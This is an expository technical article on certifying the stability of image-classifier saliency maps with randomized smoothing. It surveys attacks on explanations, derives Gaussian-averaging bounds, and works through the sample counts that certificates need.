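# Randomized Smoothing for Certifying Saliency Maps and Explanation Similarity Scores

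## Saliency maps, their fragility, and what a certificate promises

A saliency map (or attribution map) scores each feature of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a second picture in which the important pixels are bright. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, point to medical researchers who use these pictures to highlight signs of disease in photographs of the retina. But a change too small to see in the photograph can move the bright patches without changing the classifier's answer.

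Randomized smoothing limits this movement by averaging the map, or a score computed from the map, over many copies of the image with random noise added to each. Unlike the original map, the average can be given a certificate, which is a proof of how far it can move under any change to the image up to a given size.

### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The simplest saliency map comes from calculus. Given an image $x$, a classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. The gradient of that score,

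$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Many later users drop the signs and rescale the entries to lie between 0 and 1.

Take an image of five pixels with brightness values $x = (0.50, 0.30, 0.60, 0.49, 0.20)$, and a toy network whose score for one class is the larger of two weighted sums:

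$$S(x) = \max(a \cdot x,\; b \cdot x), \qquad a = (1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0), \quad b = (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0, 0).$$

The sums differ only in their weights on pixels 1 and 4, and the first sum is larger whenever pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 4. Here pixel 1 is brighter by 0.01, so the score is 1.078 and the gradient map is $a$, which ranks pixel 1 highest and pixel 4 near the bottom. Brightening pixel 4 by 0.02 raises the score by only about one percent, to 1.090, but it makes the second sum larger, so the map becomes $b$, in which the values for pixels 1 and 4 are swapped.

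Many real networks have the same structure on a much larger scale. Their basic unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at seams. The score changes gradually across a seam, but the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the seams. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, credits this description to Dombrowski and colleagues.

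Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, met the jumps as a cosmetic problem. Gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. To find out why, they moved in a straight line from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy of it. The two ends looked identical to a human, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy was to average the swings out:

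$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, independent for every pixel. The noise level $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and the sample count $q$ is the number of noisy copies. Setting $\sigma$ to 10 to 20 percent of the image's brightness range gave the best-looking maps, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies.

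Smilkov and colleagues had no correct saliency map to compare against, so they judged by eye which results looked best. They conceded that the speckle might be real, because the network might actually rely on scattered pixels. They wanted a cleaner picture and offered no guarantee about how it would change if the input image changed.

The *base map* is the saliency map of one image before any averaging. The *smoothed map* is the exact average of the base map over the noise, which nobody can compute directly for a deep network. The *estimated map* is the average over the $q$ sampled copies.

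### Measuring how far a map has moved

To compare two maps one needs a similarity score, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

*Top-K overlap* is the number of pixels that appear among the $K$ highest-scored pixels of both maps. With $K = 2$, map $a$ selects pixels 1 and 2, and map $b$ selects pixels 2 and 4. They share pixel 2, so the overlap is 1 out of 2, or 50 percent. Levine and colleagues favor this score because people nearly always rescale saliency maps before looking at them, and after rescaling little besides the ranking is meaningful.

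*Cosine similarity* treats the maps as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For the toy maps,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{1.20}{\sqrt{1.84}\,\sqrt{1.84}} \approx 0.65.$$

A value of 1 means that the maps agree up to overall brightness, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

*Rank correlation* compares the whole ordering of the pixels. Spearman's version correlates the pixels' ranks in the two maps and gives 0.1 for $a$ and $b$, so the two orderings are almost unrelated. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's version as the proportion of pixel pairs that are in the same order in both maps, which is five out of ten here.

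The same change therefore scores 50 percent, 0.65 or 0.1, depending on the measure. Cosine similarity is the highest here because pixels 2 and 3 kept their scores, while Spearman's correlation drops sharply because two pixels moved across most of the ranking. A guarantee about one of these scores does not automatically apply to another.

### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

The five-pixel image had to sit very close to a seam for its map to flip. Ordinary photographs turn out to sit close enough too, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed by searching for the worst small change. They posed the search as an optimization problem:

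$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged predicted class.}$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, $D$ measures how different two maps are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack moves every pixel value up or down in whichever direction increases $D$, trims the result back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and repeats this 300 times. Among the resulting images that keep their label, it returns the one whose map changed most. A ReLU network's map is constant on each linear piece of the network, so the search has no gradient to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the search on a version of the network with smooth units in place of the ReLUs, and the resulting images also changed the original network's maps.

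The attacker can choose how to distort the saliency map. One variant of the attack lowers the scores of the top pixels, and another moves the map's center of mass. A targeted variant raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. In one photograph that the network correctly labels a trailer truck, this variant shifted the map to a cloud above the truck.

On 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the first two variants cut the top-1000 overlap far more than random noise did. But when Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel value up or down at random by the full allowance of $\varepsilon = 8$, less than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This noise mostly reshuffled pixels locally and left the broad shape of the maps largely intact, but it shows that reading meaning into individual pixels is a problem even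 without an adversary.

They attribute the fragility to curvature. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its map never changes. In a deep network, $H$ is far from zero in some directions, and tiny changes across an image's many pixels can add up along those directions. Ghorbani and colleagues note that both maps correctly give the network's sensitivity at their own inputs, and that the fragility lies in the network.

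Newer models have the same problem. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed the maps of a convolutional network and a vision transformer in a single step, without access to the models' weights, while keeping the predicted class the same. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends such attacks to vision-language models.

### Why a robust prediction does not protect the map

The standard defense of a classifier is adversarial training, which generates slightly altered images designed to cause mistakes throughout training and trains the network to classify them correctly. This may not make saliency maps more stable, because an attack on a saliency map changes the map while keeping the label fixed by design, so there is no misclassification to correct.

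In 2019, Levine and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects saliency maps, using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one simple network normally and another adversarially, then attacked the maps of both with image changes of Euclidean length up to 10, in units of the standard deviation of pixel intensity. With $K$ set to a quarter of the pixels, the top-K overlap under attack was 58.5 percent for the adversarially trained network and 57.3 percent for the ordinary one. Two random selections of that size would share 25 percent on average. Adversarial training barely improved the overlap, although it produced maps that looked better.

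That result comes from one small network on an easy dataset. Later evidence is more favorable to adversarial training, though the benefit is partial and depends on the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how much an attack could change a map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 2 (complete reversal). Adversarial training lowered the average from 0.61 to 0.21 in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and from 0.11 to 0.08 in the transformer ViT-B/16. The ResNet figures varied a lot from image to image.

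How clean a saliency map looks is a poor guide to its stability. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why adversarial training concentrates a map on fewer pixels, but the maps of two neighboring images can both be sparse and still highlight different pixels. Training against attacks on the map itself works better. When Levine and colleagues penalized changes in the map during training, the overlap on MNIST rose above 80 percent. However, that overlap was measured under one particular attack, and a better attack might lower it.

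### The general form of a certificate

What one would like to know is the worst case. Let $m$ be a saliency map, $s$ a similarity score, and $\rho$ the perturbation bound, meaning the largest Euclidean length of the changes under consideration. The worst case is

$$s^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} s\big(m(x),\, m(x+\delta)\big).$$

For a deep network this minimum runs over a landscape with countless separate valleys, and Levine and colleagues call the exact answer "likely intractable". An attack explores some of the valleys and reports the lowest point it reached, so its result can only be too optimistic. A certificate approaches from the other side. It is a number $s^{\text{cert}}$ that one can compute, together with a proof that

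$$s^{\text{cert}} \le s^*(x).$$

If an attack reduces the overlap to 60 percent and the certificate guarantees at least 20 percent, the true worst case lies between the two. The gap can be wide. Levine and colleagues found their certificate loose for the large changes they used in their attack experiments. The certificate also covers changes that alter the prediction, which the attacks do not.

The bound $\rho$ limits the total Euclidean length of a change, which is stricter than it seems for a large image because small changes to many values add up. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values. Shifting each by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which few people would notice, gives a length of about 3.9.

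Averaging makes a proof possible. The noisy copies of two nearby images come from heavily overlapping distributions, so averages over those copies cannot differ much, and the exact limit depends on the ratio of $\rho$ to $\sigma$. In the toy network with $\sigma = 0.1$, a little over half the noisy copies of the original image fall on the side of the seam where the map is $a$, and a little under half do after the change to pixel 4. Pixel 1's score therefore drops only from 0.62 to 0.58 in the smoothed map, compared with a drop from 1.0 to 0.2 in the base map. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after the change is more than 0.99 with smoothing, up from 0.65 without it. The top-2 overlap is still 1 out of 2, because pixels 1 and 4 are now nearly tied and a small change in their scores swaps their order. Smoothing makes the scores more stable, but a ranking is safe only where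 there is a clear gap between the scores.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed map. That map has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the draws, where $\alpha$ is a small failure probability chosen in advance. The guarantee does not cover the base map, which still flips in the toy network. The same limit applies to the certificates for individual pixels in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), which sets the top-scored pixels to 1 and the rest to 0 before smoothing. A 2019 method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola does certify the base map, by computing a radius within which the gradient map stays exactly the same. But it requires a network made of linear pieces, and the radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest seam between pieces, which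 is 0.007 for the five-pixel image.

A certificate also does not establish faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. A saliency map that highlights the middle of every image, whatever the network computes, would receive a perfect certificate for any $\rho$. Real smoothed maps are much better than this, though heavy noise makes them somewhat more like it. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of training methods that keep explanations stable, since a stable map does not ensure that the model relies on the right features.

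Other guarantees concern whether the prediction stays the same when the explanation changes. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove that the prediction stays the same when a limited number of features are added to those in the explanation, or when a limited number of features outside the explanation are removed from the full input. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) estimate how often the prediction stays the same after such additions. Neither result limits how much the saliency map changes when the image changes.

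## How Gaussian noise limits the change in an average

Certificates for smoothed maps rest on an inequality about Gaussian averages. Take any function $h$ that gives every image a number between 0 and 1, such as one pixel's score in a rescaled saliency map, and write

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

for its average over the noise. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below $t$. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a position, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) \approx 0.842$ because 80 percent of draws fall below 0.842. Then for every change $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$,

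$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h(x)\big) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma} \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h(x)\big) + \frac{\rho}{\sigma}.$$

On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, the average moves by at most $\rho/\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the core of this bound for classifiers, where $h$ is either 0 or 1. Levine and colleagues extended it to values between 0 and 1, as saliency maps require.

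### The worst-case half-space

The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud around $x$, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form an identical cloud a distance $\|\delta\|$ away. At any point $z$, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta \cdot (z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the change. The ratio increases in that direction. This reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one, so the number of pixels does not appear in the bound.

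Suppose for now that $h$ takes only the values 0 and 1, and that it equals 1 on a share $p$ of the first cloud. How small can its share of the second cloud be? The region where $h = 1$ must hold a share $p$ of the first cloud and catch as little as possible of the second. The way to build it is to start where the density ratio is lowest, at the end facing away from the change, and keep filling until the share reaches $p$. The result is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat plane:

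$$A = \big\{ z : \delta \cdot (z-x) \le \sigma \|\delta\|\, \Phi^{-1}(p) \big\}.$$

No other region with a share $p$ of the first cloud holds less of the second than $A$ does. If $B$ is another such region, the part of $B$ outside $A$ and the part of $A$ outside $B$ have equal mass in the first cloud. The ratio is higher at every point outside $A$ than at any point inside, so replacing the part of $A$ outside $B$ with the part of $B$ outside $A$ cannot reduce the mass from the second cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation.

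What remains is to compute the half-space's share of the second cloud. Measured from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, a draw from the second cloud sits at $\|\delta\| + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. It therefore lands in $A$ with probability

$$P\big(\|\delta\| + \sigma Z \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\big) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the lower half of the inequality. Filling the region from the opposite end gives the upper half, with a plus sign.

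For a classifier with two classes, the lower bound implies that the majority answer among the noisy copies cannot change while $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a larger distance than earlier proofs had certified. Cohen and colleagues used this bound to build an ImageNet classifier that is provably correct on 49 percent of test images under any change with $\|\delta\| < 0.5$.

### From yes-or-no functions to scores

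A saliency score can be 0.37, and the argument so far covers only 0 and 1. Levine and colleagues closed the gap with a coin. For each image $z$, toss a coin that lands heads with probability $h(z)$, and let $H(z)$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then $H$ is a yes-or-no function, and averaging it over both the coin and the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(x+\epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{coin}}[H(x+\epsilon)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[h(x+\epsilon)\big] = \bar h(x).$$

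The same holds at $x + \delta$. The Neyman–Pearson argument still works when the function is random. A function that equals 1 at $z$ with probability 0.37 holds 37 percent of the mass there, and the trade also works with fractions of mass. Both halves of the inequality therefore hold for $\bar h$.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found a different proof independently, using slopes instead of regions. In a direction $u$ of length 1, the slope of the average is

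$$u \cdot \nabla \bar h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z\, h(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad Z = \frac{u \cdot \epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

If the average is fixed at $p$, the expectation on the right is largest when $h$ equals 1 wherever $Z$ is large and 0 elsewhere. The region where $h$ equals 1 is again a half-space, and the maximum is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian bell curve. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$ is the slope of $\bar h$ divided by this quantity, so it never exceeds $1/\sigma$. Integrating the slope along the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ gives the inequality.

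### Reading the bound

With $\bar h(x) = 0.8$ and $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$, the average stays between $\Phi(0.842 - 0.2) \approx 0.74$ and $\Phi(0.842 + 0.2) \approx 0.85$. The lowest possible averages for other starting values and sizes of change are as follows.

| Average at $x$ | $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$ | $\rho/\sigma = 0.5$ | $\rho/\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
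| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

A small shift of the cloud hardly changes an average of 0.99, because $h$ must be close to 1 across nearly the whole cloud and the shift can add few exceptions. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, in which the average changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\rho/\sigma \approx 0.80\,\rho/\sigma$ whatever its starting value. This bound is much weaker because it ignores the starting value, and for the 0.8 example it guarantees only 0.64.

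The inequality holds for every network because the proof uses only the average $p$ and the range from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "assumes nothing about $f$", the base classifier. The network can have any architecture, and $h$ can come from any saliency method with values in a fixed range, including methods that don't use gradients.

Because the bound is this general, it has to hold for the worst function with the observed average. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example where this makes it far too pessimistic. Let $\sigma = 1$, and let $h$ be 0 within a distance 0.61 of the point $x$ and 1 everywhere else. The average at $x$ is about 0.54, and it only rises as the center of the noise moves away from $x$. The bound, however, guarantees only that the average stays above 0.5 for moves of up to about 0.1.

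That gap cannot be closed without more information about $h$, because the bound is exact for a half-space. In the five-pixel network of the previous section, pixel 1 scores 1.0 where it is brighter than pixel 4 and 0.2 elsewhere, so its average depends on how much of the cloud lies in one half-space. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that share is 52.8 percent. Brightening pixel 4 by 0.02 makes $\rho/\sigma$ equal to 0.2 and lowers the share to 47.2 percent. The bound allows a fall to 44.9 percent, but the actual fall is smaller because the change crosses the seam at 45 degrees. Darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 4 by 0.014 each is a change of the same length that crosses the seam at a right angle, and it lowers the share to exactly 44.9 percent.

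However, $h$ must have a fixed range. If $h$ could be 1,000 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, its average could move 1,000 times as far as that of a function between 0 and 1, and if $h$ had no limit, neither would the movement. Any known range works, because we can shift and stretch it to run from 0 to 1, apply the inequality and then undo the change. Raw gradients have no such range, since a network can be arbitrarily steep in a narrow strip. Levine and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of every gradient entry and divide by the largest entry in the map before averaging.

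This rescaling changes what the map shows. When a pixel's gradient is positive on half the noisy copies and equally negative on the other half, SmoothGrad averages them to zero, while the rescaled version gives the pixel a high score. The rescaling also gives every noisy copy equal weight, even where the network is nearly flat.

### Signed gradients without rescaling

For SmoothGrad in its original form there is another route, through the model's output instead of its gradient. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to one class, and let $\bar F$ be its average over the noise. Then

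$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x+\epsilon)\big] = \nabla \bar F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\, F(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state the first equality in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. Applying SmoothGrad to a model gives the ordinary gradient map of a second model, whose output is the first model's output averaged over the noise. The equality requires the first model's output to be continuous, but the output can have kinks, as in a ReLU network. The second equality is Stein's lemma, which makes a certificate possible because its right-hand side contains only outputs between 0 and 1 and no gradients.

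The gradient of $\bar F$ can change only as fast as $\bar F$ curves, so the next step is to bound the second derivative. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a Gaussian average has derivatives of every order even where the base function jumps, and that one can compute them by differentiating the Gaussian density and leaving the base function alone. Doing this twice in a direction $u$ of length 1 gives

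$$\frac{\partial^2 \bar F}{\partial u^2}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z^2 - 1)\,F(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad Z = \frac{u\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The factor $Z^2 - 1$ is negative in the slab where $|Z| < 1$ and positive outside it. Since $F$ lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is largest when $F$ is 0 in the slab and 1 outside. The derivative of $-z\varphi(z)$ is $(z^2-1)\varphi(z)$, so the maximum is

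$$2\int_1^\infty (z^2-1)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = 2\varphi(1) \approx 0.484.$$

Swapping the zeros and ones gives $-0.484$, because $Z^2 - 1$ averages to zero over the whole cloud. The second derivative of $\bar F$ therefore lies between $-0.484/\sigma^2$ and $0.484/\sigma^2$ in every direction. The matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, and such a matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest curvature in absolute value. Adding up along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ yields

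$$\big\|\nabla \bar F(x+\delta) - \nabla \bar F(x)\big\| \;\le\; \frac{2\varphi(1)\,\rho}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{0.484\,\rho}{\sigma^2}.$$

This limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole map, regardless of the number of pixels. It is tighter than the limit that Wang and colleagues published, which has $2\sup|F|$ in place of 0.484 and so equals $2\rho/\sigma^2$ when the output is a probability. Subtracting one half from the output does not change its gradient and lowers their limit to $\rho/\sigma^2$, which is still about twice as large. In their experiments on image classifiers trained for three datasets, SmoothGrad withstood attacks better than plain gradient maps on most similarity measures, which is consistent with the theory.

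Two groups had worked on the curvature of Gaussian averages in 2020, with a different aim. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, and Mohapatra and colleagues wanted to protect a classifier's label, and they asked how much it helps to know the gradient of the average as well as its value. If the gradient at $x$ is zero, a half-space is no longer possible, because a half-space always produces a slope. The worst case becomes a slab, with $F = 1$ between two parallel planes and $F = 0$ on both sides. For an average of $p$ at $x$, the lowest possible value after a change of length $\rho$ is then

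$$\Phi\!\left(w - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(w + \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) - 1, \qquad w = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right).$$

For small $\rho$, this expression is less than $p$ by about $w\varphi(w)\,\rho^2/\sigma^2$, which corresponds to a curvature of $2w\varphi(w)/\sigma^2$. The curvature is largest at $w = 1$, where $p$ is about 0.68, and its value there is $2\varphi(1)/\sigma^2$. The exact result for labels thus contains the same constant as the bound on the gradient.

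For labels, knowing the gradient of the average as well as its value has helped little in practice. If the average is 0.6, the value alone guarantees a majority up to a distance of $0.25\sigma$, and a gradient known to be exactly zero raises this to about $0.68\sigma$. But few gradients are zero, and one has to estimate them. In 2020, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gain, even on digit images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, until they drew ten million noisy copies per image. Mohapatra and colleagues report only small improvements for changes limited by Euclidean length.

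The curvature bound matters more for a saliency map, since the gradient is what needs protecting. The strength of that protection depends on the gradient's original length. By the slope formula above, the length of $\nabla \bar F$ is at most $\varphi(0)/\sigma \approx 0.40/\sigma$. With $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$, the gradient can change by up to $0.097/\sigma$, about a quarter of that maximum. But if the smoothed gradient's length is only $0.1/\sigma$, the bound does not rule out a change that reduces it almost to zero.

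The bound also needs an output with a fixed range. Many saliency maps use the class score before the network converts it to a probability, which has no fixed range. If the length of the network's gradient were instead known to be at most $L$, every component would lie between $-L$ and $L$, and the first inequality of this section, scaled to that range, would limit the change in the smoothed gradient to about $0.80\,L\rho/\sigma$. But computing the smallest such $L$ for a deep network is NP-hard, and the limits that people can compute are usually very large.

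SmoothGrad describes the averaged model, but Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that its map also gives useful information about the original model's nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For a network with one ReLU layer, they show that the difference between the smoothed model's gradient at an input and its gradient at the closest point with another label shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma$. They conclude that the smoothed gradient is nearly perpendicular to that boundary. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, for which they offer experiments.

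### When some noisy copies do not count

Gaussian noise can push pixel values below black or above white, and in other applications it can produce inputs that violate a physical or logical constraint. Clipping the values back into range before passing them to the network preserves the inequality, because clipping followed by $h$ is also a function with values between 0 and 1.

Discarding invalid copies is riskier. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study classifiers that vote only among the noisy copies that pass a filter. A label's vote share is then the probability that a copy passes the filter and gets that label, divided by the probability that a copy passes at all. The Gaussian inequality controls each probability separately, but the denominator changes when the image changes, so the inequality need not hold for the ratio.

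Khilji and colleagues show that the vote shares do obey the same limit of $\rho/\sigma$ on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale when the accepted inputs form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with every pixel between black and white is convex, so discarding out-of-range copies would be sound, though hardly any copies of a large image would be in range.

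For other filters, the ordinary formula can certify something false. One of Khilji and colleagues' counterexamples uses a single input coordinate and $\sigma = 1$. The filter keeps a copy only if the classifier is more than 90 percent confident, which leaves the points below $-1$, all with label 0, and the points above 1, all with label 1. At $x = -0.1$, label 0 gets 57.6 percent of the surviving votes, and the ordinary formula certifies it up to a distance of 0.19, but the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the certified distance for a confidence filter that other researchers had released. They prove that vote shares among the surviving copies do not guarantee any distance in general, because for any share below 100 percent, some filter puts the label change arbitrarily close to the input.

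A saliency map would run into the same trouble if it were averaged only over the noisy copies that keep the original predicted class, since the region where a deep network predicts one class is rarely convex. The inequality does cover averages over all copies, so a valid bound can be built from those. Suppose that one copy in ten keeps the class and that $h$ averages 0.9 over those copies. Treating 0.9 as an ordinary average would guarantee 0.86 after a change with $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$. Over all copies, with the discarded ones counted as zero, $h$ averages 0.09 and $1-h$ averages 0.01. The first can fall to 0.062 and the second can rise to 0.017, so the average over the copies that keep the class is only guaranteed to stay above 0.78.

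Khilji and colleagues prove the corresponding result for labels and offer an alternative that sometimes certifies more. The alternative requires a proof that, at any center within reach of the change, the surviving copies never spread much more widely than the original noise. In an example where the filter keeps two parallel bands, the true distance to a label change is 0.1. Counting over all copies certifies 0.041 and the alternative certifies 0.095, while the ordinary formula gives 0.119, which is too large.

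## How many samples the estimate needs

The Gaussian inequality uses the exact average $\bar h(x)$. For an ImageNet image, this is an integral over 150,528 dimensions, and nobody can compute it for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues call this the one major drawback of randomized smoothing. A certificate therefore requires drawing $q$ noisy copies of the image, averaging the results, and proving a bound on how far that average can be from the exact one. This bound is the estimation error $c$.

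### From one pixel to the whole map

Let $\hat h(x)$ be the average of one pixel's score over $q$ independent copies, with every score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$P\big(|\hat h(x) - \bar h(x)| \ge c\big) \le 2e^{-2qc^2}.$$

The proof exponentiates the error and applies Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. For any $\lambda > 0$,

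$$P\big(\hat h(x) - \bar h(x) \ge c\big) \le e^{-\lambda qc}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(h(x+\epsilon)-\bar h(x))}\Big)^q \le e^{-\lambda qc + q\lambda^2/8}.$$

The power $q$ appears because the copies are independent. The last step uses the fact that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z])}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any random variable $Z$ confined to an interval of length 1. Choosing $\lambda = 4c$ minimizes the right-hand side, giving $e^{-2qc^2}$, and accounting for errors in the other direction doubles this bound.

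A map has $d$ pixels, and a certificate usually needs all of them to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one pixel misses its margin is at most the sum of the individual chances, $2d\,e^{-2qc^2}$. This step, the union bound, holds even though the pixels' errors are strongly related, as they must be when every pixel is averaged over the same copies. Setting the sum equal to the failure probability $\alpha$ and solving for $c$ gives

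$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\alpha)}{2q}}.$$

Levine and colleagues use this margin in their certificates. For an ImageNet image with $\alpha = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 15.6, and the margins are as follows.

| Sample count $q$ | Estimation error $c$ | Gap $2c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.790 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.177 |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 78,054 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 7.8 million | 0.001 | 0.002 |

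The last column shows how far apart two pixels' estimated scores must be to tell which exact score is higher, since one estimate may be too high by $c$ and the other too low by $c$. This gap does not yet account for any change to the image. With 50 copies, the gap is 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Levine and colleagues judged far too large for practical use, so they drew $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ copies.

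The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{q}$, so a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as many copies. The number of copies grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels. For $c = 0.01$, a single pixel needs about 18,400 copies, and all 150,528 together need 4.2 times as many. An image with ten times as many pixels would need another 15 percent. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 25 percent.

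In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify the label of one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. Gradient maps take longer because each copy also requires a backward pass through the network.

### Why fifty copies look like enough

These numbers seem to contradict the advice in the SmoothGrad paper, which reports little change in its maps beyond 50 copies. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a dog photograph, whose map stabilizes at around 50 to 70 copies.

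A viewer sees the typical error, but the certificate has to cover the largest error among all 150,528 scores. If a pixel's score has standard deviation $s$ across the $q$ noisy copies, the typical error of its average is $s/\sqrt{q}$. For scores between 0 and 1, $s$ is at most 0.5, so with 50 copies the typical error is at most 0.07. Doubling the number of copies lowers this limit only to 0.05, a change that is hard to see in a picture. If every pixel's scores varied as much as possible, the margin would have to be about five typical errors, or roughly 0.36, to cover all the errors in 95 percent of runs. Hoeffding's margin of 0.395 is only slightly larger than this worst case requires, but it is wider than necessary for the many pixels whose scores vary much less.

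A saliency map that stops changing as $q$ increases may still be poor. Zhou and colleagues point out that more copies bring the estimate closer to a limit determined by $\sigma$, and that this limit still contains speckle. They attribute part of the speckle to noise that pushes pixels out of the valid brightness range. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with $\sigma$ at 20 percent of the range, this happened to 12.6 percent of the pixel values, and increasing $q$ does not change that share.

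### Where the noise level enters

The formula for $c$ does not include the noise level $\sigma$, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, and the scores lie between 0 and 1 however noisy the copies are. With 8,192 copies, $c$ is 0.031 at any noise level.

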